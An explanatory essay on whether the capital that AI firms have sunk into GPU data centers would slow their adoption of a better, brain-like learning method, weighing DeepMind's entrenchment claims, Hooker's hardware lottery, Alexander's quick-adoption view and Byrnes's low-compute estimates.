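# Sunk capital in AI data centers and the adoption of a new learning paradigm

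## What has been built, and what a change of method could require

Sunk capital in AI data centers is money that companies have already spent on chips, buildings and power equipment for artificial intelligence and could not get back if they changed their plans. Most of it supports the scaling paradigm, in which AI is built by training large neural networks, today mostly transformers, with ever more computing power ("compute") and data. It is debatable whether this spending would slow a move to a demonstrably better, more brain-like way of learning. The owners might defend what they have built, or they might use the same machines for the new method within months. The new method might also need so few machines that owning many would hardly matter. The outcome depends largely on what the machines do, what they cost, and how well a new method would run on them.

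### How a dense-training cluster works

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in tables called matrices. During training, a program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by weight matrices. The last layer produces a prediction of the next token. The program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, a procedure called backpropagation. It adjusts every weight slightly and moves on to the next batch of text. Repeating this process over trillions of tokens is called pretraining.

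Nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication, and its volume is easy to estimate. Each token costs about two arithmetic operations per weight on the way forward and four on the way back, so:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Meta published unusually detailed figures for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its training. Such models are trained on accelerators, which are chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. The usual accelerator at the time, Nvidia's H100, performs at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. A single H100 at full speed would have needed about 1,200 years. Meta used up to 16,384 of them at roughly 40 percent of their top speed, which reduces the time to just under ten weeks.

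Accelerators reach such speeds only when they perform many operations on each number they fetch from memory, because they calculate much faster than they fetch. An H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number. When it multiplies two square matrices of *n* rows, it performs 2*n*³ operations on 3*n*² numbers, or 2*n*/3 operations per number. With 8,192 rows, that is about 5,500 operations per number, and the arithmetic units stay busy. When it multiplies one such matrix by a single list of numbers, it performs only about two operations per number, and the units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, suit these chips because in training they process all the tokens of a passage together, which combines the tokens' separate lists of numbers into one large matrix. The recurrent networks that preceded them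 read a passage one token at a time.

The chips must also work in sync. The weights of Llama 3.1 fill about ten times the memory of one H100, so engineers split the matrices among several chips, which exchange partial results within every layer. They then run many copies of this arrangement on different text. After each training step, the copies average their corrections and begin the next step with identical weights, so the slowest chip delays all the others. A dense-training cluster, thousands of accelerators doing large matrix multiplications in sync, therefore needs very fast links between its chips and tolerates faults poorly. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1, about one every three hours.

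### What the build-out has cost

Four companies account for much of the construction: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, was about $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count. In February 2026, they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The plans had grown to about $725 billion by the end of the first-quarter reports, according to Particle.news' *Big Tech Posts AI-Fueled Beats as Capex Plans Swell to $725 Billion* (2026), and to $745 billion in July. After the third-quarter reports at the end of October, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the companies' forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX* and got $720–740 billion. Microsoft contributed most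 to the small decline, cutting its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers of capacity were delivering late. Several of the companies have told investors to expect more spending in 2027.

| Company | Spent July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
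| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The figures are Fitzgerald's, except for Microsoft's quarterly spending, which comes from the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The Financial Times total for the quarter is slightly lower, at $207 billion. Nearly all of the difference is in Amazon's figure, apparently because Fitzgerald counts Amazon's finance leases.

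The Financial Times counted $1.1 trillion of capex by the four companies over the whole AI boom, from 2023 to the end of June 2026, as relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026). The third quarter brings the total to about $1.3 trillion. The $1.1 trillion and the $745 billion then planned for 2026 both include the first half of that year, so they cannot simply be added together, although the headline of Morales (2026), *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, presents the second figure as an addition to the first.

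All of these totals include spending on things other than AI training. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026), and about a third of the company's third-quarter capex went to businesses other than its cloud division. Spending within the cloud divisions covers clusters that train models, machines that run finished models for customers, and ordinary servers for storage and business software. AI does explain most of the growth. Amazon (2026) attributed a $94.8 billion rise in its yearly purchases of property and equipment primarily to AI.

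The four-company total also excludes other large spenders. Those four companies and the cloud company Oracle spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers in Tennessee, planned to invest another $88.1 billion that year, according to Finance.ua. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so the cost of their clusters appears largely in other companies' books. They still count as incumbents, which here means any firm that already owns or rents large AI clusters and sells models trained on them.

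Most of this equipment is new. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales had always grown at that rate, the chips sold in the last twelve months would hold about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the next twelve months would add one and a half times the existing stock. Both figures are lower when measured in dollars, because a dollar buys more computing power each year. Even so, an industry growing this fast has a lot of new equipment to lose and even larger purchases still to make.

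### Four terms from economics

A *sunk cost* is money already spent that no present decision can recover. Someone with a non-refundable train ticket who is then offered a lift has lost the fare either way, so they need only consider which journey is better. An accelerator is only partly a sunk cost, because its owner can sell it or rent it out. The sunk part is the purchase price minus what the owner could still get for the chip.

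An asset's *opportunity cost* is what it would earn in its best other use. A family that keeps boxes in a spare room pays nothing extra for the space but gives up the rent a lodger would pay. A laboratory that reserves its own cluster for a month of experiments gives up a month of customer fees, even though it bought the chips long ago.

A *stranded asset* loses most of its value before the end of its planned life. For example, if a plumber buys a diesel van a year before the city bars diesel vehicles from the center, the van still runs but is of little use to him. The risk varies within a data center because its parts have different planned lives. Alphabet expects servers and network equipment to last about six years and buildings seven to forty.

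*Lock-in* is the persistence of a technology because of past choices, even where a better one is available. A family may stay on one messaging app even though every member prefers another, because nobody gains by switching alone. Each member is acting reasonably, so lock-in differs from the mistake of persisting with something because it was expensive. In AI, engineers' skills and years of software written for one kind of chip could keep a method in use even if every firm ignored its sunk costs.

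### What "brain-like" means here

A "brain-like" learning algorithm here means one modelled on how the brain learns and different in kind from today's pretraining. In a looser sense, every language model is already brain-like, because artificial neural networks took their name and some of their first ideas from the brain. In pretraining, a single error at the output leads to corrections in every layer, and the weights usually stay fixed once training ends. Neurons in the brain exchange brief electrical pulses, or spikes. The connection between two neurons strengthens or weakens largely according to nearby activity, and it keeps changing while the animal acts. Researchers have tried to reproduce several of these features, including spikes, local learning rules, and continual learning.

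No such method now rivals language models. In September 2026 the three highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, all belonged to large language models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. It attributes the fall largely to the accumulation of many small improvements, and to a lesser extent to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. The report also names paradigm shifts as one of four routes by which AI might advance beyond human level. In recent years, though, firms have mostly absorbed small changes rather than a change of method.

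### Three cases

The term "paradigm change" is too vague to predict from, because it could mean new software on the same chips or a method that makes installed GPUs useless. People who expect incumbents to switch within months may have the first in mind, while those who expect ruinous losses have the second. Both could be right about the method they are picturing. The effect on a cluster's owner depends on how much compute the new method needs and whether the installed chips can supply it, which gives three cases.

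A **compatible method** runs well on the accelerators already installed. Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm is an example, though it does not rival present methods. It replaces the backward pass of backpropagation with a second forward pass. The network processes real examples in one pass and false ones in the other, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real examples and weakly to the false ones. The learning rule is local, like the brain's, but the arithmetic is still matrix multiplication, which GPUs handle well. Hinton found the algorithm somewhat slower than backpropagation on small problems. If a much better algorithm of this type appeared, a cluster's owner would have to change the software and retrain the models but could keep the chips. Genewein and colleagues observe that a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more hardware, so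 the installed machines would become more productive.

An **ill-fitting method** needs a lot of compute, but on a different kind of chip. One example would be a very large network of spiking units, in which only a few units fire at any moment and each firing affects a scattered set of others. A GPU would have to fetch many separate numbers and do very little with each, and an H100 is idle over 99 percent of the time under those conditions. Intel's experimental Loihi 2 chip places memory next to the arithmetic units and does most of its work only when a spike arrives. If a superior method ran well only on such chips, a firm would have to order huge numbers of them, and its existing accelerators could become stranded assets, even if the buildings and power supply kept much of their value.

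A **low-compute method** needs so little compute that training does not require a large cluster. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age thirteen, while Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 100,000 times as much text. If a program could learn from as much language as a child hears, using a single server with eight accelerators, a university department could train a leading model, and owning a 100,000-chip cluster would give little advantage in training. The definition covers only training, and running the finished model for hundreds of millions of people might still keep many data centers occupied.

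The borders between the cases depend on cost, and an awkward fit does not by itself make a method ill-fitting. The time a training run takes on a given cluster is

time = operations needed ÷ (top speed of the cluster × share of that speed in use)

Suppose a new method runs only one-fiftieth as many operations per second on existing chips as a transformer does, but needs one-thousandth of the operations to reach the same ability. Training would take 50/1,000, or one-twentieth, as long on the same machines. A specialized chip might do better, but the owner of the old cluster could start at once and order new chips later. If the method instead needed one-tenth of the operations, training would take five times as long as with a transformer, and the owner would have to buy different hardware before gaining anything.

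## The view that the invested capital entrenches the scaling paradigm

A method that required new hardware would be awkward for the firms best able to develop it. Some researchers think this already shapes the field. In their view, the industry keeps improving large neural networks because it bought its machines for them, while other ideas never get the money or the fair tests that might show they are better.

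### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind, itself an incumbent, made this case in its April 2025 safety plan for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match highly skilled people at most mental work. Such a plan depends on what kind of AI developers will build, and DeepMind assumed, based on six claims, that the current paradigm would remain dominant. Claims 1 to 3 are that more computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven progress, that these trends can continue until about 2030, and that they will keep producing better systems. Claims 4 to 6 concern the obstacles facing a rival paradigm.

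In Claim 4, DeepMind argues that the current paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in capital and expertise. Developers have invested heavily in infrastructure because they expect the paradigm to keep succeeding, and these long-term commitments are expensive to change. DeepMind argues that because the investments "specifically target the current paradigm," it would be hard for a new one to use them as efficiently. To show the scale of investment, it cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. On expertise, it argues that demand for certain skills has led universities and companies to teach them (Coursera's AI courses drew 6.8 million enrollments in 2023), and that people with those skills are best placed to improve the methods they already know.

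Claim 5 is that continued progress reduces the incentive to research other paradigms. Research on an unproven paradigm is riskier, and foundational work takes longer to produce results. Developers have also built infrastructure and a workforce for the current paradigm, and leaving it "risks stranding these assets."

DeepMind itself raises one objection to Claim 5. If frontier AI needs exponentially more computing power, it will also need ever more capital, which makes a cheaper paradigm more attractive. DeepMind replies only that, "on balance," it expects the current paradigm to keep attracting the vast majority of research investment. That may well be true, but a small share of such a large total could still pay for a lot of research. One-thousandth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026 is more than $700 million.

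Claim 6 is that there is little evidence of a mature alternative with similar promise. DeepMind knew of no alternative, even at an early stage, that came close to competing. DeepMind concedes that this does not settle the matter, since science has had many paradigm shifts.

The argument is weaker than it first appears as a forecast about brain-like methods. DeepMind defines the current paradigm broadly, as the use of growing compute and data, learning and search, and new algorithms that make better use of them. Its two examples of alternatives are systems that barely learn and digital emulations of human minds. A brain-like algorithm that improved with more compute would apparently count as progress within the paradigm, so Claim 4 would not apply to it. Even under a narrower definition, the premise that a new method would use existing machines inefficiently holds only for methods poorly suited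 to them. A compatible method could use them well, and a low-compute method would not need them for training.

### The hardware lottery

An older argument concerns the chips themselves. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which became competitive only after researchers began running them on graphics chips designed for video games, although most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s. Software can have the same effect. For decades, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that are well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks, and this helped rule-based AI stay dominant.

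Using a 2019 estimate, Hooker wrote that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Researchers who could not influence chip design therefore treated hardware as "a sunk cost to work around." She uses "sunk cost" loosely, since most of these researchers had never paid for the chips. The available hardware constrained their work, and would have done so equally if they had rented every machine by the hour.

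The dollar figure was probably already too low for the most advanced chips. In 2018, the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that designing a chip of the upcoming 5-nanometer generation would cost about $540 million. A university laboratory cannot pay that, but it is less than one-thousandth of the four big companies' planned capex for 2026. The delay is the more serious obstacle for them. A chipmaker must also expect demand to last, which favors algorithms that already have customers. Hooker cites a rule of thumb that hardware is worth developing only if it will be used for more than three years.

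She predicted that chips would become more specialized and that unusual ideas would become more expensive to pursue. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds a shift from general-purpose GPUs toward specialized chips, although GPUs remain the default for training because of their software and flexibility. Existing demand also influences companies that set out to build something different. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents transformer-like models for the company's experimental chips, which compute with random fluctuations. Extropic still expects such hardware to lead to new kinds of model eventually, but it cites the demand for transformers and the large installed base of GPUs as reasons to accommodate both now.

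Algorithms can also influence which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it. The paper also acknowledges that the dominant paradigm shapes which tools people develop.

### Three mechanisms of entrenchment

Discussions of entrenchment often combine three different mechanisms. Firms and researchers may search less for alternatives. Alternatives may do badly in tests because the available chips do not suit them. Firms may also be reluctant to switch even after an alternative has proved superior, and only this third mechanism clearly requires sunk capital.

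Even researchers who own no hardware can neglect alternatives to the current paradigm. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes a very high "switching cost" that comes from software, skills and intuition. Someone who works outside neural networks has to build basic tools, has less sense of what might succeed, and can expect less recognition. Every new result on neural networks widens the gap. The main software libraries also exist largely to perform backpropagation, which makes them a poor starting point for many brain-like learning rules.

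Two features of real neurons show that unsuitable hardware is only part of the explanation. Spiking has never caught on, which Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute largely to the difficulty of running it on standard chips. Biological neurons also transform their inputs before adding them, while artificial ones add first and transform the sum. Copying the biological order would often require changing only one line of code, but it hasn't caught on either. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the field has little interest in biological realism for its own sake. Another possibility is that the change brings too little benefit.

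Culture and commercial motives would push a firm toward scale even if it had not yet bought any chips. Donald MacKenzie, writing in the London Review of Books in 2026, describes scale as "deeply embedded in the culture of AI," partly because larger networks vindicated researchers whom most of the field had doubted. He also cites the widespread belief that the firm with the best model will take most of the market.

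Hooker's recent explanations are similar. Asked why large technology companies were not changing course, she blamed "massive inertia" and the separation of the teams responsible for different stages of training, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models’* (2026). In February 2026, her new company, Adaption Labs, announced $50 million in funding to develop models that keep learning after release. She said a traditional frontier laboratory could not achieve the company's aims because the work would be split across teams, according to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026).

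Hooker's own alternative does not seem to require new chips. One technique leaves a large model's weights unchanged and chooses among small add-on models for each question. She told Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, that her co-founder "makes GPUs go extremely fast." She also said that the present architecture was reaching saturation. If she is right, the logic of Claim 5 reverses, because slower progress gives firms more reason to explore. But seven months later, large language models still held the top three places on Epoch AI's index.

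The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long complained that investors put enormous sums into scaling while leaving other approaches short of money, including the combinations of neural networks and symbolic reasoning that he favors. His complaint is mainly about where new money goes, which investors can change regardless of what they have already spent. The distinction between new and past investment also applies to DeepMind's Claim 5. Risk and long delays would discourage research even at a firm that rented all its machines, and only the fear of stranded assets depends on what the firm has already bought.

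**Worse test results.** A good idea can also fail because researchers test it on the wrong hardware. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design in which small groups of units "vote" on how the parts of an object fit together. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its performance fell sharply on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimized for matrix multiplication. Graph neural networks, which pass information only between linked items such as neighboring atoms in a molecule, have a similar problem. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a transformer is mathematically a graph network in which every item is linked to every other, so it computes with large, dense matrix multiplications. Ordinary graph networks, whose calculations are sparser, are "orders of magnitude slower to train" on current hardware, except on some very sparse or very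 large graphs.

Researchers can easily mistake slow execution for poor learning. The method in the earlier example needs one-tenth of a transformer's operations but takes five times as long on existing chips. A researcher who gave both methods the same number of GPU-hours would stop the new one after a fifth of its training, and it would probably look inferior. Comparing them by operations would favor the new method, but that would also be misleading if nobody could build a chip that ran it quickly.

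Unsuitable hardware also discourages researchers from looking for new methods, because they expect those methods to run poorly on it. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer "the ultimate winner of the GPU era." The paper proposes a method based on local computation, but implements it as a standard convolutional network so that GPUs can run it efficiently. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that the economics of GPUs made the transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice." *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that designing chips and models together could lock in "what is merely expedient," and gives text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps, as an approach that might suffer. It also acknowledges that focusing on ideas that suit existing machines can speed up progress.

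This handicap depends on which chips are on the market, so it affects a start-up that rents GPUs for a week as much as a firm that owns 100,000. Past spending adds to it indirectly, because GPU sales fund better GPUs and software. But an idea's poor fit with current chips is not evidence that it would work on others, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

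**Reluctance to switch.** Capital already spent could directly make a firm reluctant to switch, since a firm that owned no clusters and had signed no long leases would have few assets that a switch could strand. This part of the argument also has the least evidence. DeepMind gives the risk of stranded assets as a reason for firms not to research alternatives, but does not discuss what they would do once a rival method had proved itself. Hooker's historical examples concern ideas whose value few people could see at the time. Neither source describes an AI company that turned down a demonstrably better method to protect its machines. Their arguments are much stronger as an explanation of why a better method might be demonstrated late, or by a company with little money for computing.

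## The view that incumbents would adopt a better method quickly

Firms that neglect the search for new methods might still adopt one immediately once someone else shows it works. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a response to people who think artificial general intelligence must be far away because large language models cannot reach it. Even if they are right about language models, he says, the next paradigm would spread much faster than the last one because the machines for it already exist.

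OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, five years after the transformer appeared. Alexander argues that most of that time was spent scaling up, which nobody would have to do again. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, he says, any frontier laboratory "willing to bet on it" could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. If scaling stalled, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories tried proposals they already had, after which progress would resume from where it had stopped.

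### How much time the existing machines would save

Published figures support the claim about scale. The larger model in the original transformer paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, took about 3.1 × 10²³, or roughly 14,000 times as many. The 16,384 accelerators that Meta used for Llama 3.1 could match GPT-3's total in about 13 hours.

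"Brain-scale" compute is harder to estimate. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match what the brain does. Twenty years at that rate come to about 6 × 10²³ operations, which Meta's cluster could perform in a little over a day. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If matching the brain takes a hundred times as many operations, the cluster would need nearly four months, which is still feasible.

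The claim about the five years is weaker. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten essay pointed out that AI research needs many experiments, often one after another, and guessed that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's compute. The dates support this. OpenAI had GPT-3 by mid-2020 and released ChatGPT two and a half years later. In between, it worked out how to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which Alexander himself lists as a separate advance.

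Another reader noted that transformers had succeeded commercially before ChatGPT, when Google put a smaller one, BERT, into its search engine. Google announced this in October 2019, a little over two years after the transformer paper. That is much faster than five years, and Google had far less compute then than it has now, but it still took years rather than months.

### What quick adoption depends on

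Alexander does not set out his argument formally. For incumbents to switch within months, four things would have to be true:

1. A small experiment can show that the new method is better.
2. The laboratories with large clusters learn of the result.
3. Their chips can run the method efficiently.
4. Competition punishes a laboratory that waits.

**Small experiments.** Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), helped to produce several of the earlier breakthroughs. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." In the 1990s, he said, people with good ideas could manage only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He argued that computers are now so large that proving a new idea may not take much more compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set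 off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs of the time, which Sutskever estimated were equal to about two of today's. He accepted that more compute helps a company build the best possible system, especially when everyone is using the same paradigm.

Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer gradually, as it kept working with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with less compute than its rivals, would know which of perhaps fifty ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel countered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever has an interest in the answer, since SSI's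 prospects depend on ideas mattering more than scale.

Patel's objection counts against SSI more than against quick adoption. If a small result only justifies a larger test, the incumbents are the firms best able to run that test. A laboratory with 100,000 accelerators could try a promising method on 1,000 of them and keep 99 percent of its cluster for other work.

**Learning of the result.** Researchers used to publish most important ideas in AI, including the transformer. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about why people learn from much less experience than models do, but could not explain them because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely." Other companies may be equally guarded.

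Secrecy matters less if the idea comes from a university. One of Alexander's readers argued that nearly all investment goes to language models, so a new paradigm would have to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, within academia before anyone else took an interest. Alexander agreed that academia was the more likely source, although he thought investors were willing to fund strange ideas. Another reader pointed out that Sutskever, Yann LeCun, Mira Murati and David Silver had each raised more than $1 billion for what the reader called non-LLM start-ups. Others doubted the label, since little is known about what these companies are building and some of it may well rest on language models. A start-up with a breakthrough could probably hide how it worked for a while, but it would have to reveal the product before long if it wanted customers. Rivals would then know that a better method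 existed and could try to hire people who understood it.

The step in Alexander's argument that depends most on what kind of method arrives is running it on existing chips. A reader objected that companies are building their clusters for the matrix multiplications that transformers need, and that we shouldn't assume these machines would suit a new paradigm "out of the box." The same reader wondered whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which developed around language models, would be well placed to take advantage of a different paradigm.

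Alexander's essay answers this only indirectly. He expects general AI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. If he is right about deep learning, GPUs would most likely suit the new method. But the brain's example does not establish this, because a spiking network is also a neural network and runs poorly on GPUs. Another reader made a similar point about the brain's parallel and cyclical structure, and added that scaling also takes data. If a method had to learn by acting in the world, a laboratory could have enough chips but very little data to train on. A method that learned as efficiently as a child would need less experience, but robots would still have to gather it.

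A laboratory with a large GPU cluster has a reason to switch to a better method if that method runs well on GPUs. Suppose the new method needs one-tenth of the compute to reach a given ability. A laboratory with $10 billion of chips could then match what would have taken $100 billion of the same chips under the old method. A rival that also had $10 billion of chips but refused to switch would have to buy another $90 billion of hardware to keep up. Refusing would save it nothing, because its existing chips could run either method. The rival might worry that more efficient training would leave chips idle, but cheaper AI could also increase demand, and its refusal would not stop competitors from using the method.

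### What laboratory leaders say they would do

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* that general AI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He said Google could pursue larger versions of current methods and entirely new architectures "with maximum force" at the same time. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he said about half of the effort went to scaling and half to innovation, according to the transcript in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*.

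This sounds very different from DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, in which the company expected the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment. Both can be true if much of the "innovation" improves existing models. Hassabis was sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose networks behind products such as Gemini, would be a key component of general AI, and unsure only whether they would be the sole component. He rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. So he has described a company ready to add to its present models. A brain-like method that replaced them would be a harder test of Google's willingness to change, and he has not said how Google would respond to such a method. Laboratories also kept the transformer when they adopted earlier changes, such as reasoning training and mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token passes through only a few of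 many sub-networks).

According to Versolexis' *Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, Hassabis named compute first when asked about the biggest bottlenecks in AI, and not only because laboratories need it to scale up their systems. A new method would therefore have to compete with other projects for time on the machines, even at one of the world's richest companies. Clear evidence that the method was better would be more likely to secure that time than a hunch.

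### How the argument fares in the three cases

All four conditions could hold for a compatible method. The small experiment is the condition most likely to fail, because some ideas work well on a few GPUs and then stop improving at larger scales. If the advantage held in larger tests, a first full-scale training run could plausibly happen within months, with a polished product some time later.

If the new method suited GPUs poorly, they could not run it efficiently, and small experiments on them would understate its value. Competition would still push laboratories to switch, but they would first have to obtain different hardware. If nobody had designed a suitable chip, developing one could alone take two to three years, by the estimate Hooker used in *The Hardware Lottery*, so "a few months of confusion" would be far too short an estimate.

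Hardware would not stop incumbents from adopting a low-compute method, and a small experiment could fully demonstrate it. The condition most likely to fail is that the laboratories learn of the method early. An inventor who could train a leading model on one server would not need a partner with a cluster and could keep the method secret until the model was finished. Once the incumbents understood the method, they would have every reason to copy it.

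### Adoption after proof and the search before it

Alexander concedes that while language models keep improving with scale, new paradigms "won't be necessary" and frontier laboratories will not risk pursuing them. DeepMind similarly claims that progress reduces the incentive to look elsewhere. Sutskever gives a similar account of the recent past. He told Patel that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, since more data and compute reliably produce a better model, while telling researchers to discover something may produce nothing. In his view, scaling "sucked out all the air in the room," and there are now more companies than ideas.

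Alexander and the believers in entrenchment therefore disagree mainly about what happens once a method has proved itself. Even if he is right about adoption, a better method could still go undiscovered for decades. By his own dates, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network, and modern deep learning. One reader accused him of assuming an "Invisible Hand" that delivers a new paradigm whenever the old one runs out. He replied by citing an argument by Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman that he had summarized in an earlier essay. A reader who went back to his earlier writing found the claim that paradigms appear once enough compute is available, but little support for it. As a counterexample, the reader suggested that researchers could have adopted backpropagation at least ten years earlier than they did, and saw no sign that a lack of compute had held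 them back.

A stall might also reduce the money available to search for a new method. One reader predicted an economic crash in which capex fell by orders of magnitude until the industry found a new source of excitement. Someone replied that scaling had seemed to hit a wall around 2024 without causing a collapse, and that customers would still want more data centers for the AI they already had. Another reader thought laboratories would have a year or more to find an alternative, because they can keep improving an existing model with further training after larger pretraining runs stop helping. He expected a delay spread over six to twelve months. A stall is a realistic possibility. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind say the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, although they think progress could also continue without major obstacles until then.

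Smaller laboratories do not have to wait for scaling to stall before trying other methods. One reader said that scaling has already "hit a wall" for companies with only hundreds of millions of dollars, and asked why they had not been working through the unusual proposals. Another cited a new paper in which a small laboratory claimed to need 100 to 1,000 times less data and compute. The replies suggest that a larger company might assign a few researchers to such a method and wait to see whether it kept improving with scale, while academics short of compute tested it for free. If the method stopped improving before it matched the best existing models, it would remain "a research toy."

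## The view that a brain-like method would need little of this capital

A small laboratory with a better method would still depend on the owners of large clusters if the method needed scale to match the best existing models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that a brain-like method would not need that scale. He believes language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of algorithm to reach it with "shockingly little compute."

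Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch might take about one consumer gaming GPU, and 1,000 times less compute than developers were using to train language models in 2022. He also guesses that once the method produced its first impressive results, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. Tens of thousands of people and organizations could then train such a system. Byrnes hopes nobody finds the method soon, because he expects it to be very dangerous, but his numbers are also relevant to what large clusters would be worth.

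### Where the estimate of one GPU comes from

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that a PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. This assumes that researchers have already spent three years improving a widely known method, so the first working version might need much more computing power.

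He starts from the connections between neurons, called synapses:

operations per second ≈ synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and each signal counts as one operation, it performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate goes up to 10¹⁷ because he allowed for up to ten times as many synapses and up to 100 operations per signal. An RTX 4090 graphics card performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second.

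Byrnes considers even 10¹⁴ generous, because programmers could copy what the brain's algorithm does without simulating neurons. He compares this to running old video games on a PC. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could play games written for the 3-megahertz Super Nintendo, with minor errors. A program designed to reproduce the console exactly had trouble running on a 3,000-megahertz machine. By analogy, he would lower the brain estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, but he does not justify that number.

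Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which a 4090 could read through 100 times a second. In 2024, he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his original probabilities.

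For training, Byrnes reasons that raising a person to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate that puts the ratio of training to use at several hundred million for language models, and admits that he has no good explanation for the difference. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second comes to about 6 × 10²² operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, his 2022 comparison, took about 2 × 10²⁵. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², which is reasonably close to the brain figure for estimates this rough.

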